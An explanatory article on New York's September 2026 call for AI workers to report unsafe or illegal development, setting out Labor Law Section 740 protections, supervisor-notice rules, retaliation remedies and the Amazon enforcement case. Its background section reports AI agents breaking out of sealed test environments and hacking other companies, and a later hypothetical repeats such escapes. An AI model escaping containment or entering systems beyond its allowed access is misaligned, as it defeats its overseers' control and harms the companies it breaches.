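# The New York Attorney General's September 2026 AI whistleblower alert: worker protections, enforcement powers and the complaint portal

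## What did the Attorney General ask AI workers to report?

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking people who work on artificial intelligence to tell her office about unsafe or illegal practices in AI development. The alert directed them to the online whistleblower portal that the office has run since October 2019, where they can complain confidentially and without giving a name. A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organization to someone who can act on it. Some New York laws forbid employers to punish workers for such reports, and others let the state take a company to court over the reported conduct. The two sets of laws differ in scope, so workers need to know about both.

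### What the alert covered

The fullest news account is *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from FingerLakes1.com, a news site in upstate New York. James addressed employees of AI companies and "others with information about possible violations", and the guidance applied to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. Besides the engineers who train models, that could include a contractor who labels data or a salesperson who knows what the company told its customers.

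James asked for information about how companies develop AI products, including conduct that may violate state or federal law. The word "including" leaves room for reports of unsafe but legal practices. Not all reporters described the request so broadly. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026), published on the day of the alert, said the state was soliciting complaints from employees at AI companies "that may be skirting state law". *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) described a portal for tech workers who know of "dangerous and potentially illegal AI development". A worker who saw only Clark's summary might not report a serious danger that seemed legal.

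According to FingerLakes1.com, the alert named three laws:

- The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents quickly. James will be able to take companies to court for breaking it, and her office helped to draft it.
- The SHIELD Act, also a New York law, requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep private data secure.
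- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, is the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. State officials gave it as an example of the federal laws that come within the office's wider civil authority over privacy, hacking, fraud and other illegal conduct.

Only the RAISE Act was written for AI, and it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. If a worker reported in autumn 2026 that a developer had published no safety measures, the developer had not violated the Act and James could not sue it on that ground. The SHIELD Act and the CFAA already applied, but they cover data security and computer intrusion, which are a small part of what an AI worker might consider unsafe.

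James did not name any company or investigation, so workers could not tell from the alert whether her office was interested in their employer. FingerLakes1.com also reported no definition of an unsafe practice, which leaves each worker to judge what is worth reporting.

FingerLakes1.com and Spangler also did not mention any law against retaliation, which means punishing or threatening a worker for making a protected report. The alert itself may have mentioned one, since news reports leave things out. But people who heard of the alert through these reports learned that they could withhold their names, not what rights they had if their employer worked out who had complained. AI workers have some reason to worry about retaliation. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article by whistleblower lawyers, describes how AI companies have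 used confidentiality agreements to stop employees from speaking out.

James was inviting a new group of workers to use a portal that was almost seven years old. The headline *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) also misled readers by giving the impression that the state had just built it.

### The summer before the alert, and the autumn after

The alert followed several security incidents. Spangler describes cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was hacked in July. The AI company Anthropic said it had blocked people who tried to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Earlier in September, executives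 of several major AI companies had called for the whole industry to slow down.

The RAISE Act's start date was also approaching. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Four days after the alert, James joined Hochul at a press conference where the governor announced the first full-time hire at DIGIT. This new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run registration and incident reporting under the Act.

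None of the reporting establishes that the alert was a response to the break-ins. Spangler lists it among the state's attempts to control the industry, along with a one-year moratorium on building large data centers, and does not say that any incident prompted it. James gave a general reason, saying that her office was monitoring cybersecurity, economic and other safety risks from new AI systems and that the technology's promise did not excuse companies from obeying the law.

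Two months later, on 17 November, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit is part of that division, and the office was still building the team, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Neither outlet reported a case resulting from the September alert.

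### What an attorney general does with a report

Every American state has an attorney general. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes them in *What Attorneys General Do* as the chief legal officers of their states, who advise state agencies and represent the public interest. New York voters elect their Attorney General. Her office describes her on the job site Idealist as both the state's chief legal officer and the "People's Lawyer".

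The second role has grown over about half a century, as the New York office moved from mostly defending the state against lawsuits to bringing its own on behalf of the public (Liebman, 2021). Robert Abrams, a former New York attorney general, said in 1996 that the modern office had begun "to take the offensive lead on behalf of the public interest". Asking industry insiders for tips is part of this newer work, because an office that chooses its own cases needs a way to learn about misconduct. Attorneys general also investigate AI companies together. In June 2026, a coalition of them asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026).

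James's powers over companies are mostly civil. In a civil case, she sues on behalf of the state and asks a judge to order the company to stop a practice or pay money, for example. In a criminal case, the government accuses a person or company of a crime, and a conviction can bring a prison sentence. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while in a civil case it is usually enough to show that a claim is more likely true than not, according to FindLaw. UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks* links the lower standard to the lower stakes, since nobody faces jail in a civil action unless they disobey a court's orders.

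A worker's report can lead to a civil case under Section 63 of New York's Executive Law, reproduced in Justia's *General Duties* (2025). If the office suspects repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in a business, it can issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, before it goes to court. If the evidence holds up, James can ask a judge to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages. She can also settle without a lawsuit by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise by the company to stop. If the company breaks that promise, proof of the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the underlying law, which the company then has to answer. A worker's report can therefore be useful without proving the case, because it tells investigators which documents to demand.

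District attorneys, the local prosecutors, conduct most criminal cases, as the New York Court of Appeals observed in *People v. Gilmour* (2002). Another New York decision, available on FindLaw, repeats the rule that the Attorney General is "without any prosecutorial power except when specifically authorized by statute". Section 63 lets her prosecute when the governor requires it, or when the head of a state agency asks her to investigate a crime connected with that agency's work. She can also prosecute perjury in her own investigations. None of these powers covers AI development in general. An employee who reports that a developer hacked another company may give James grounds for a lawsuit, but federal prosecutors would normally bring any criminal case under the CFAA.

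### Protection for the worker, power over the company

Whistleblower protection laws determine whether a company may fire or threaten a worker for making a report, while enforcement laws determine whether James can make the company stop the reported conduct or pay money for it. A report can meet the requirements of one kind of law but not the other.

The main law protecting private employees in New York is Section 740 of the Labor Law. According to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing to a public body, which includes a law enforcement agency, a practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes is against the law or creates "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Either ground suffices, so a worker who reports a grave enough danger does not also have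 to believe that the employer is breaking a law. James, however, cannot sue over danger alone, because she needs a violation to use Section 63 or any of the laws named in the alert.

An engineer testing a new model might find that it gives usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The company could describe the risk in its published safety plan, follow the plan, deceive nobody and still release the model. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) explains that the original RAISE Act bill banned companies from releasing unsafe models, whereas the final law requires only a warning in the safety plan. The release is therefore lawful unless another law forbids it. The engineer can still report the danger to the Attorney General, but James might have no case to bring even if she agreed with the whole complaint. Section 740 can protect the engineer from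 being fired for reporting it, provided that the danger is substantial and specific enough and the report meets the statute's other conditions.

If the company had assured its customers that its tests found no such ability in the model, the danger to the public would be the same, but James could look into suing for fraud because the company would have made a false statement in the course of business. A worker who reports a hazard should therefore also tell the office what the company has said about it, and to whom.

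Conversely, James may be able to act on a report from someone Section 740 does not protect. For example, an independent security researcher might discover that an AI company has left its users' private information open to anyone online. The researcher's report could give James a strong case under the SHIELD Act. But Section 740 protects only employees, former employees and individual contractors who report on the business they work for, and the researcher has never worked for the company. James invited reports from "others with information" as well as from employees, so some of the people she addressed fall outside the state's main whistleblower law. Employees whom Section 740 does cover can sue to get their jobs back if they are fired for reporting, but that case is separate from any James brings over the conduct itself, and they cannot count on hers to undo the firing.

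## Which reports about unsafe AI does New York's Labor Law protect?

Section 740 protects a worker who reports unsafe AI only if the worker reasonably believes there is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The worker must also usually try to tell a supervisor before going to the Attorney General. The court decisions on these rules involve banks, hotels, a dental office and other ordinary workplaces, so applying them to AI requires some inference. Employers must post a notice of the section where staff will see it. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the section's full text.

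### Who counts as an employee

The current text on FindLaw defines an employee as a person who works for pay under an employer's "control and direction". Former employees also count, as do individual contractors who are not employers themselves. A freelancer hired by a developer to probe a model for weaknesses would count, but the owner of a testing firm with two staff would not. The section applies to any company with at least one employee, so start-ups are not exempt.

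People who work for one company on another company's models have weaker protection. Section 740 covers reports about a practice "of the employer", and a data labeler's employer may be an outsourcing firm rather than the AI developer. If the labeler reports the developer and the outsourcing firm fires them for it, the firm can argue that the report was about another company's practice.

Judges do not always read that phrase strictly. Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim, Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026) quotes the decision in *Ophir v. Koneksa Health*, where a man was fired less than a month after complaining that an employee had spiked a woman's drink at a corporate event. The judge let his claim go ahead even though he had reported one person's act and not a company policy. The ruling does not establish protection for a report about a different company.

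Section 740 mainly covers private workplaces, but in *Arnold v Metro-North Commuter R.R. Co* (2026), the New York Supreme Court let a sheet metal worker use it against a public railroad. Despite its name, the Supreme Court is a trial court, and its judges do not have to follow one another's decisions. In *Pickering v Teladoc Health Inc* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, an employer disputed whether the section covers people who work outside New York.

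### Reporting, giving evidence and refusing

An employer may not retaliate because a worker does any of these things:

- tells a supervisor or a public body about the practice, or threatens to tell them
- gives information or testimony to a public body that is investigating the practice
- objects to the practice or refuses to take part in it

A complaint through the Attorney General's portal is a report to a public body. An employee who answers questions from the Attorney General's investigators is also giving information to a public body. An engineer who refuses to sign a misleading test report may be protected even without contacting the government. Journalists are neither supervisors nor public bodies, so on a plain reading the section does not protect employees who leak to the press.

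These rights apply "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". The legislature added those words in 2021, and they matter to safety staff, whose job is to find and report problems. Without them, a company could argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was doing routine work rather than whistleblowing.

### What changed in January 2022

The old version of section 740, reproduced in Thomson Reuters' *§ 740. Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021), protected a report only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered the public. The only exception was health care fraud. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law, in relation to retaliatory actions* (2021), which took effect on 26 January 2022, shows the amendments line by line.

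| | Before the amendments | Since the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | No mention in the definition | Included |
| Independent contractors | Excluded | Included, unless they are employers |
| Violation of law | Actual violation that also endangered the public, or health care fraud | Reasonable belief in a violation |
| Danger without a violation | Not enough | Reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger |
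| Telling a supervisor before a public body | Always necessary | Good-faith effort necessary, with five exceptions |

The law can now protect an engineer who reports that a developer is lying to investors, or one who reports a dangerous but lawful model. Neither would have had a claim under the old law, even if they were right, because the lie did not threaten anyone's health or safety and the model was lawful.

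Courts have still applied the old test in some recent decisions because the events happened before the change. In June 2024, the New York Supreme Court used it in *Khan v Arena Serv. Co., LLC* (2024) for a worker who had reported an alleged stock fraud in 2021. Four months later, the Appellate Division, First Department, ruled in *Spiegel v 226 Realty LLC* (2024) that the new belief standard applies to older cases too. A federal judge disagreed in 2025, according to Mondaq's *A Look Back on the Retroactivity of New York's Amended Whistleblower Protection*, and rejected a claim about an employer's pandemic loans because the worker had shown no risk to public health or safety. This dispute does not affect anyone who reports now, but a worker reading a decision needs to know which version of the law the judge applied.

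### Does a report to the Attorney General qualify?

The Attorney General's office is a public body under the law. The definition includes any state "law enforcement agency" or "prosecutorial office", and any state "regulatory, administrative, or public agency". The office fits several of these descriptions, so an employer would have little room to argue that a worker had reported to the wrong place. The 2021 act added executive departments, along with the bureaus and offices of every public body on the list, so DIGIT also qualifies as an office within a state department.

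Section 740 does not limit protection to reports that the public body has power to act on, so a report about a lawful but dangerous model can qualify. As the judge explained in *Arnold*, a worker sues the employer, and the public body only receives the report.

### Telling a supervisor first

Section 740 protects a worker's report to a public body only if the worker has first made "a good faith effort" to bring the practice to a supervisor's attention and given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. A supervisor is someone who directs the worker's performance or a manager with authority to correct the problem, so telling a colleague on another team is not enough. The section does not specify how many days the employer must be given. A judge would presumably give a company less time to secure an exposed database than to redesign a training program.

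This rule is hard to reconcile with the alert's offer to let AI workers complain without giving their names. A worker who warns a supervisor has already told the company who is worried, so if James's investigators send a subpoena a month later, the company will have an obvious suspect. A worker who skips the warning may stay anonymous, but if the company finds out who complained and no exception applies, Section 740 does not protect the worker for that report.

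There are five exceptions. The AI examples are inference, since they do not come from decided cases.

- **Imminent danger:** "there is an imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety". A model that is already helping a user plan an attack might qualify. A hazard that the worker expects from next year's model would not.
- **Concealment:** the worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or some other cover-up. A manager who has deleted test logs before would give good grounds for that belief.
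- **Children:** the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a minor's welfare. One example is a chatbot that encourages teenagers to hurt themselves.
- **Physical harm:** the worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to the worker or anyone else.
- **A supervisor who already knows:** the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor is aware of the practice and will not correct it. An engineer whose manager read the failed test results and ordered the release anyway has a strong argument.

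Relying on the imminent danger exception alone is risky for a worker. The exceptions for concealment, physical harm and a supervisor who already knows depend on what the worker reasonably believes. The imminent danger exception doesn't mention reasonable belief, so an employer could argue that the danger must have been real. An engineer who honestly misjudged a test result might then lose protection for going straight to the state.

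The duty to tell a supervisor applies only when a worker discloses a practice to a public body, not when the worker refuses to take part in it or gives information to an office already investigating it. If James's investigators contact an employee about an open inquiry into the practice, the employee can answer without warning anyone at the company. A worker who files an unprompted complaint cannot assume this exception applies, because the alert did not name any company under investigation.

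### How judges assess a reasonable belief

A worker can be wrong about the law and still be protected. In *Callahan v. HSBC Holdings plc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered the case of Stephen Callahan, a trader. He told managers, and later a lawyer at a federal regulator, that colleagues were trading on advance knowledge of clients' orders, an illegal practice called front-running. By his account, the bank denied him a promotion, withheld his bonus, suspended him and then fired him.

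HSBC argued that Callahan had not given the details that would separate front-running from legal trading. The judge answered that Callahan only had to believe, not prove, that a violation had occurred, as long as a reasonable person with the same training and experience could believe it too. Callahan pointed to specific trades, conversations on the trading desk and a customer's complaint, and the judge let all his Section 740 claims proceed. The test came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects people who report securities fraud, but the judge used the same analysis for Section 740.

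Because the test takes account of training, the same belief may be reasonable for one AI worker but not for another at the same company. A data labeler might reasonably think that a use of customer data is illegal, even though the company's privacy lawyer ought to know that it is not.

*Spiegel* is the strongest state-court authority on this point because an appeals court decided it. Michael Spiegel, a hotel desk agent, had complained about open windows without safety bars, a blocked fire exit and construction work without permits. He could not prove an actual violation, and the trial judge dismissed his claim. The First Department revived it, ruling that the lack of such proof no longer defeated his claim.

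Workers do need to be specific about what the employer did. In *Pierce v Better Holdco, Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered five complaints that Sarah Pierce, an executive at the mortgage company Better, said she had made to its chief executive. The judge accepted three of them:

- Pierce warned that a mass layoff would break laws on advance notice.
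- She objected to a securities filing that attributed about 30% of certain loans to unpaid web traffic, when her data showed no more than 12%.
- She challenged a profit forecast that the company's own figures contradicted.

The judge rejected Pierce's complaint that the chief executive had misdescribed Better's online platform, because she had not explained what the false statement was, who received it or why it mattered. The judge also rejected her complaint about an internal email, because she gave no reason to think the email broke a law. The parties later settled, according to Inman's *Better settles with former exec who filed whistleblower suit* (2024), so a jury never decided whether Better had retaliated.

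A worker's complaint in court must identify the employer's particular practices but need not cite a statute, a rule the New York Supreme Court repeated in *Azhar v BlackRock Inc* (2026). Hamdan Azhar had told a supervisor that a contract had gone to a company where another supervisor's husband was a managing director, and that nobody had disclosed the relationship. BlackRock fired him a week later. The judge thought someone at a financial institution could plausibly believe this was illegal self-dealing, and left BlackRock free to contest that later. Azhar's separate claim about discrimination against Muslim colleagues failed because he gave no details of what they had suffered.

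Most of these rulings came early in the case, when a judge must assume the worker's account is true. They establish what kind of report can support a lawsuit, but none of them is a finding that the employer broke Section 740.

### When a danger is substantial and specific

The amendments made danger a separate ground, but they may not have changed what counts as a danger. In *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), the New York Supreme Court dismissed a claim by Nicole Cueto, who was fired 15 days after telling a senior vice president that her manager was coughing at work and might be contagious. The judge found no sign that lawmakers had wanted to expand the meaning of public danger, so he or she relied on older decisions, under which a worker needs "more than mere speculation" and the danger must generally be to the public at large. An assault by a coworker, for instance, did not qualify.

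The same court had reached the opposite result in *Hannah v Lifebridge Dental PLLC* (2023). Robert Hannah, a dentist, reported that a colleague with symptoms of Covid-19 was working without a mask. Hannah's employer fired him later that month. The judge found that no masking rule applied to the office, but let the claim proceed because Hannah had alleged that he reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger.

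The facts may explain the different results. Hannah knew that his colleague had tested positive five days earlier, and he could point to unvaccinated patients in the office. Cueto had only seen symptoms, and she complained in 2024, after the emergency had passed. But the judges' approaches also differed, with the *Hannah* judge concentrating on what the worker reasonably believed and the *Cueto* judge on whether the danger itself was too speculative. The *Cueto* judge did not discuss *Hannah* and wrote that no New York state decision had yet analyzed the amended law. A worker who reports a danger that involves no violation cannot be sure which approach a judge will take.

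These decisions make evidence of a particular hazard important for an AI worker. A test result or an incident log is better than a prediction, and identifying who is at risk also helps. The danger does not have to be imminent unless the worker relies on the imminent-danger exception to report without first going to a supervisor.

### Four AI cases

Suppose a developer tells hospitals that its medical chatbot passed an outside safety review, but an engineer has seen the report showing that it failed. Section 740 very probably protects the engineer for reporting the false claim. It is settled that the engineer needs only a reasonable belief in a violation and does not have to show any danger to health. A judge would probably treat the false safety claim like the false loan figures in *Pierce*, because lying to customers to win a sale is an ordinary kind of fraud, though this is an inference.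 A complaint that the company "exaggerates how safe its AI is" would be much weaker because it would not identify a false statement.

A report about a skipped safety test is a harder case. A company's internal policy might require managers to check whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and they might skip the check to meet a release date. If no law requires the test, the worker cannot rely on the broken policy alone. That point is settled in the First Department, which ruled on an employee handbook in 2023. The same trial judge followed that ruling in both *Cueto* and *Azhar*.

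An engineer who wrongly believes that the law requires the test is protected only if that belief is reasonable. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) took a strict view of a similar mistake in a Sarbanes-Oxley case against the insurer AIG. It ruled against Katzel, a former employee who had mistaken something for a regulatory requirement. Hinshaw's *Implications for New York Employers* quotes the court's conclusion that the belief was not objectively reasonable because no such legal requirement existed. The ruling does not bind judges who apply Section 740, but an employer would cite it.

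The engineer's better argument is danger, though whether it would succeed has to be inferred. The employer would say that skipping a test proves nothing about the model. The engineer could answer with other evidence, for example that the previous version gave usable instructions and that the new one is more capable. The report resembles *Hannah* if the engineer has such evidence and *Cueto* if not. If the company told anyone that it had run the test, the report would also concern a false statement.

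A general worry about advanced AI probably gets no protection, even if the employee is sincere and many experts agree. A fear that the company is racing toward systems nobody will be able to control involves substantial harm, but it does not identify a particular practice that creates a specific danger, and a judge who followed *Cueto* would call it speculative. None of the courts in these decisions ruled on such a report, so this is also an inference, though a fairly safe one.

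The same employee would have a far stronger claim to protection if they reported a particular event, such as the company's agents twice breaking out of a test environment and managers planning to run them again without fixing the fault. That report would describe a practice and a hazard shown by past incidents. If the agents had entered another company's computers, the employee could also reasonably suspect a violation of the law against hacking.

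In the last case, an employee of a large developer reports in December 2026 that the company has not published the safety measures that the RAISE Act requires. The company has clearly not violated the Act, because it has not yet taken effect. Whether Section 740 still protects the employee depends on whether the mistake was reasonable, and no decision directly answers that. *Cueto* weighs against the employee. The judge there found it incredible that a worker in 2024 still believed that expired pandemic orders imposed a legal duty, and an employer would make the same point about a law that has not taken effect. In the employee's favor, the Attorney General's alert listed the RAISE Act among the relevant laws more than three months before its effective date. A labeler who relied on the alert has a fair argument that the mistake was reasonable, but a compliance lawyer would struggle to make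 that argument.

The employee could instead report that the company plans to ignore the Act once it applies. In *Pierce*, the judge counted warnings about a layoff that was about to break the law, as well as complaints made afterward. But Better carried out that layoff within weeks, under laws already in force, and Section 740 refers to a practice that "is in violation of law". An employee who can wait until January, and finds that the company still has not published its measures, can then report an actual violation. A second report in January would not protect an employee from punishment for a complaint made in December.

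## What can a worker do if the employer retaliates?

A worker who suffers retaliation can sue the employer under Section 740 and ask a court for the job back, lost pay and legal costs. The worker has two years to file and cannot count on the state to sue instead. The Attorney General sued Amazon over its treatment of two warehouse workers, but an appeals court dismissed her case in 2022 because federal labor law governed the dispute.

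### What counts as retaliation

Section 740 forbids an employer, or anyone acting for it, to "discharge, threaten, penalize, or in any other manner discriminate against" workers for using their rights under the section. The text on FindLaw gives three kinds of example:

- **Harm at work:** dismissal, suspension or demotion, or a threat of any of these.
- **Harm to a former employee's career:** acts or threats that would damage the person's current or future employment. A company might warn another AI developer against hiring an engineer who had reported it.
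- **Immigration threats:** contacting or threatening to contact the US immigration authorities, or telling any government agency about a worker's suspected immigration status. The ban also covers threats about the worker's family or household.

Other punishments can count too, because the section introduces these examples with "including". An AI researcher could argue that a company penalized her by cutting off her access to computing power or moving her to a project with no prospects. A judge would have to decide whether the change was bad enough to be an adverse action.

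A threat can break the law even if the employer never carries it out. But a worker who has lost no pay has little to recover, so a lawsuit over a threat alone would mainly be a way to get a court order against further retaliation.

### How a lawsuit works

The two-year deadline for suing under Section 740 runs from the retaliation, not from the worker's report. If a company demotes an engineer in March and fires her in November, it is safest to count the two years from March. Before the 2022 amendments, the deadline was one year. Nothing in Section 740 pauses the deadline while the Attorney General considers a complaint.

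The worker can file in the county where the retaliation happened, where the worker lives or where the employer has its main place of business. The employer will often start by asking the judge to dismiss the claim, as in most of the cases described above. If the claim survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The employer can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial, and either side can insist on a jury.

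To win, the worker has to show four things:

1. The worker made a protected report, or did something else that Section 740 protects.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer took action against the worker.
4. The employer did so because of the report.

Federal courts use nearly the same test for retaliation under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, according to a decision quoted in Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Dismissed; Knowledge of Sexual Harassment Complaints Lacking* (2025).

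Few employers admit to firing someone for whistleblowing, so workers often rely on timing to prove the fourth point. In a case brought by a former employee named Klein, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that he was dismissed soon enough after some of his reports to suggest a connection. He still lost because he could not reasonably have believed that the misconduct he reported was his employer's practice. A long gap helps the employer. In *Irrera v Bernstein*, a 2025 New York state court decision, the defendants argued that a dismissal eight months after the alleged whistleblowing showed no causal link.

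The employer has a defense if it acted on "grounds other than" the worker's use of protected rights, so reporting does not protect a worker from a dismissal that would have happened anyway. An AI company might say that it was cutting staff, or that the worker performed poorly or broke its security rules. The worker can argue that the stated reason is a pretext, for example by showing that colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs.

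A worker who sues also risks having to pay the employer's legal fees, which the judge may order if the claim was "without basis in law or in fact". Losing is not enough by itself, so the risk is small for an engineer who has test records and was dismissed at a suspicious time. The risk is greater for someone who reported only a general worry about advanced AI, because a judge might find that the claim never had a legal basis.

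### Proving that the employer knew about an anonymous report

An employer cannot retaliate for a report it does not know about. In the decision that Pospis Law quotes, an employee named Scivetti lost her retaliation claim because she did not allege that the defendants knew of her complaints. Her claim was under Title VII, but a worker would face the same problem under Section 740, which forbids retaliation only "because" of protected conduct.

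Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. If an engineer complains to the state without giving her name and the company fires her a month later, its managers can say they did not know who complained. She would need evidence that they knew she had.

In *McCormick v. NYU Langone Medical Center*, available on FindLaw, respiratory therapist Victoria McCormick said the hospital fired her for complaining to the state Department of Health about an event there. She sued under Section 741, a related law for health care workers. According to the decision published by the New York State Courts, someone called the hospital's internal hotline eight days after her complaint, described her as a "whistleblower" and said she was going to be fired for it. The hospital also failed to provide a sworn statement from the man who decided to dismiss her. The appeals court let her case continue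 because a jury could find that he knew about her complaint.

An AI worker might look for similar evidence in managers' messages, such as a guess about who had contacted the state or a mention of a sudden search of one person's files. The worker may not see those messages until the two sides exchange documents in the lawsuit, and must first persuade a judge that the claim is plausible.

The duty to warn a supervisor can help a worker prove retaliation, because a dated email to a manager is good evidence that the company knew about the concern. The warning is itself a protected report, so an engineer fired soon after sending it can base a lawsuit on it without proving that the company knew about her complaint to the state.

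A colleague who is wrongly suspected of being the whistleblower is in a weaker position. Section 740 prohibits retaliation against an employee because "such employee" made a report, objected or gave evidence, and the colleague did none of these. A judge might read the section more generously, but its wording favors the employer.

### What a court can award

Section 740 says that a court "may" order any of the following, so none of them is automatic:

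- an injunction, which is an order to stop the retaliation
- reinstatement in the same job or an equivalent one, or front pay, which replaces future earnings when the worker does not return
- restoration of full fringe benefits and seniority
- back pay, meaning compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration"
- the worker's reasonable legal fees and costs
- a civil penalty of up to $10,000
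- punitive damages, if the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton"

The list does not mention compensation for emotional distress. A worker can add claims under other laws or an employment contract, because Section 740 leaves those rights intact. The plaintiff in *Irrera*, for example, sued over a $125,000 bonus as well as retaliation.

Suppose an AI company pays an engineer $240,000 in salary and $30,000 in benefits a year, then fires her for making a protected report. She is out of work for nine months before finding a job that pays $204,000, with equally good benefits. She wins her case two years after the dismissal, and the judge awards a year of front pay instead of reinstatement. These figures are invented, and the calculation subtracts her earnings from the new job.

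| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Salary during nine months without work | 9 × $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Benefits during the same nine months | 9 × $2,500 | $22,500 |
| Lower salary for the next 15 months | 15 × $3,000 | $45,000 |
| One year of front pay | 12 × $3,000 | $36,000 |
| **Total** | | **$283,500** |

If her lawyers charge $200,000 and she has to pay them herself, she keeps only $83,500. An order that the employer pay her legal fees can matter more to her than the civil penalty, which could add at most $10,000. Section 740 does not specify whether that penalty goes to the worker or to the state. It also sets no amount for punitive damages, so she cannot plan on a particular sum.

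### Could the engineer recover lost equity?

Many technology companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, once she has stayed long enough, and a dismissed employee usually loses whatever has not vested. Suppose the engineer had $400,000 of unvested shares, due to vest in equal parts over four years. By the time she won her case, $200,000 would have vested. Including that sum would raise her total to $483,500, before subtracting any shares from her new employer.

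Section 740 does not mention equity, so whether a fired worker could recover it has to be inferred. Her best argument rests on the phrase "other remuneration", which must cover something besides wages and benefits and fits shares granted in return for work. The company would answer that she had agreed to forfeit unvested shares when her job ended, whatever the reason. She could reply that an employer should not benefit from a forfeiture it caused by breaking the law. Her argument seems stronger than the company's for shares that would have vested before the judgment. It is harder to make for shares due to vest years later, because she might have left the company by then anyway.

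Even if a judge agreed with her, the two sides could dispute the value of the shares. A private company's shares have no daily market price, and an AI company's share price can change greatly between a dismissal and a trial. Reinstatement would avoid part of this dispute if the judge also restored her old vesting schedule.

### If the worker signed an arbitration clause

Many employment contracts contain an arbitration clause, which is an agreement to take disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires judges to enforce these clauses, including for claims under state employment laws, and Section 740's right to a jury is unlikely to change that. If the engineer sued despite a valid clause that covered her claim, the company could ask the judge to halt the lawsuit and send her to arbitration.

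A worker whose case goes to arbitration would still have her rights under Section 740, and an arbitrator can normally award the same remedies as a judge. But there would be no jury, the hearing would usually be private and she would have very little chance to appeal. Privacy could suit an engineer who does not want future employers to know about the dispute, but it also means that other workers at the company might never hear of it.

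The worker should check the contract early for its filing rules and any claims it excludes. A clause in the contract does not stop the worker from reporting to the Attorney General, and it does not bind her office because the office never signed it. The US Supreme Court applied that principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), when it let a federal agency sue for an employee who had agreed to arbitrate.

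### Can the Attorney General sue over retaliation?

Section 740 lets an employee sue and does not mention the Attorney General. James has tried to act against retaliation under Section 63(12), which lets her sue over repeated or persistent illegality in business. The New York State Attorney General's *Complaint* (2021) against Amazon treated violations of Section 740 as such illegality.

The case began with complaints from current and former employees, which the 2026 alert also invites about AI. In March 2020, Christian Smalls and Derrick Palmer told managers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island that the company was not protecting workers from COVID-19. On 30 March they joined a protest outside the building, and Amazon fired Smalls that evening, saying he had broken a quarantine order and social distancing rules. In April it gave Palmer a final written warning, also over social distancing.

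James's investigators used subpoenas to collect evidence that these reasons were pretexts. According to the complaint, a human resources employee wrote that firing Smalls did not seem justified, and a human resources manager agreed. About 90% of the penalties for social distancing violations at the warehouse were milder than the final written warning Palmer received. A worker suing alone would want similar evidence but could not demand it before filing a lawsuit.

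James asked the court to order back pay and an offer of reinstatement for Smalls, the withdrawal of Palmer's warning, and training for staff and managers. She also wanted Amazon to give up profits. Amazon moved the case to federal court, but Rakoff (2021) sent it back, explaining in *Opinion & Order* that the state had a stake in the case separate from the two workers' claims, partly because only the Attorney General could seek those profits. He decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Amazon had retaliated.

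Amazon had meanwhile sued James in another federal court to stop her from regulating its response to the pandemic. The judge dismissed that suit in August 2021 and wrote that the state had a "legitimate interest" in making employers obey its labor laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Loses Bid to Halt New York Warehouse COVID Safety Probe* (2021). Two months later, a state trial judge allowed James's case to proceed.

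### Why the appeals court dismissed the Amazon case

In May 2022, New York's Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously reversed the trial judge in *People v Amazon.com* and ended the case. The court relied on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a subject for federal regulation. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities", in which workers act together to improve or defend their conditions. Under *Garmon*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision, disputes about such activities are generally for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, to decide.

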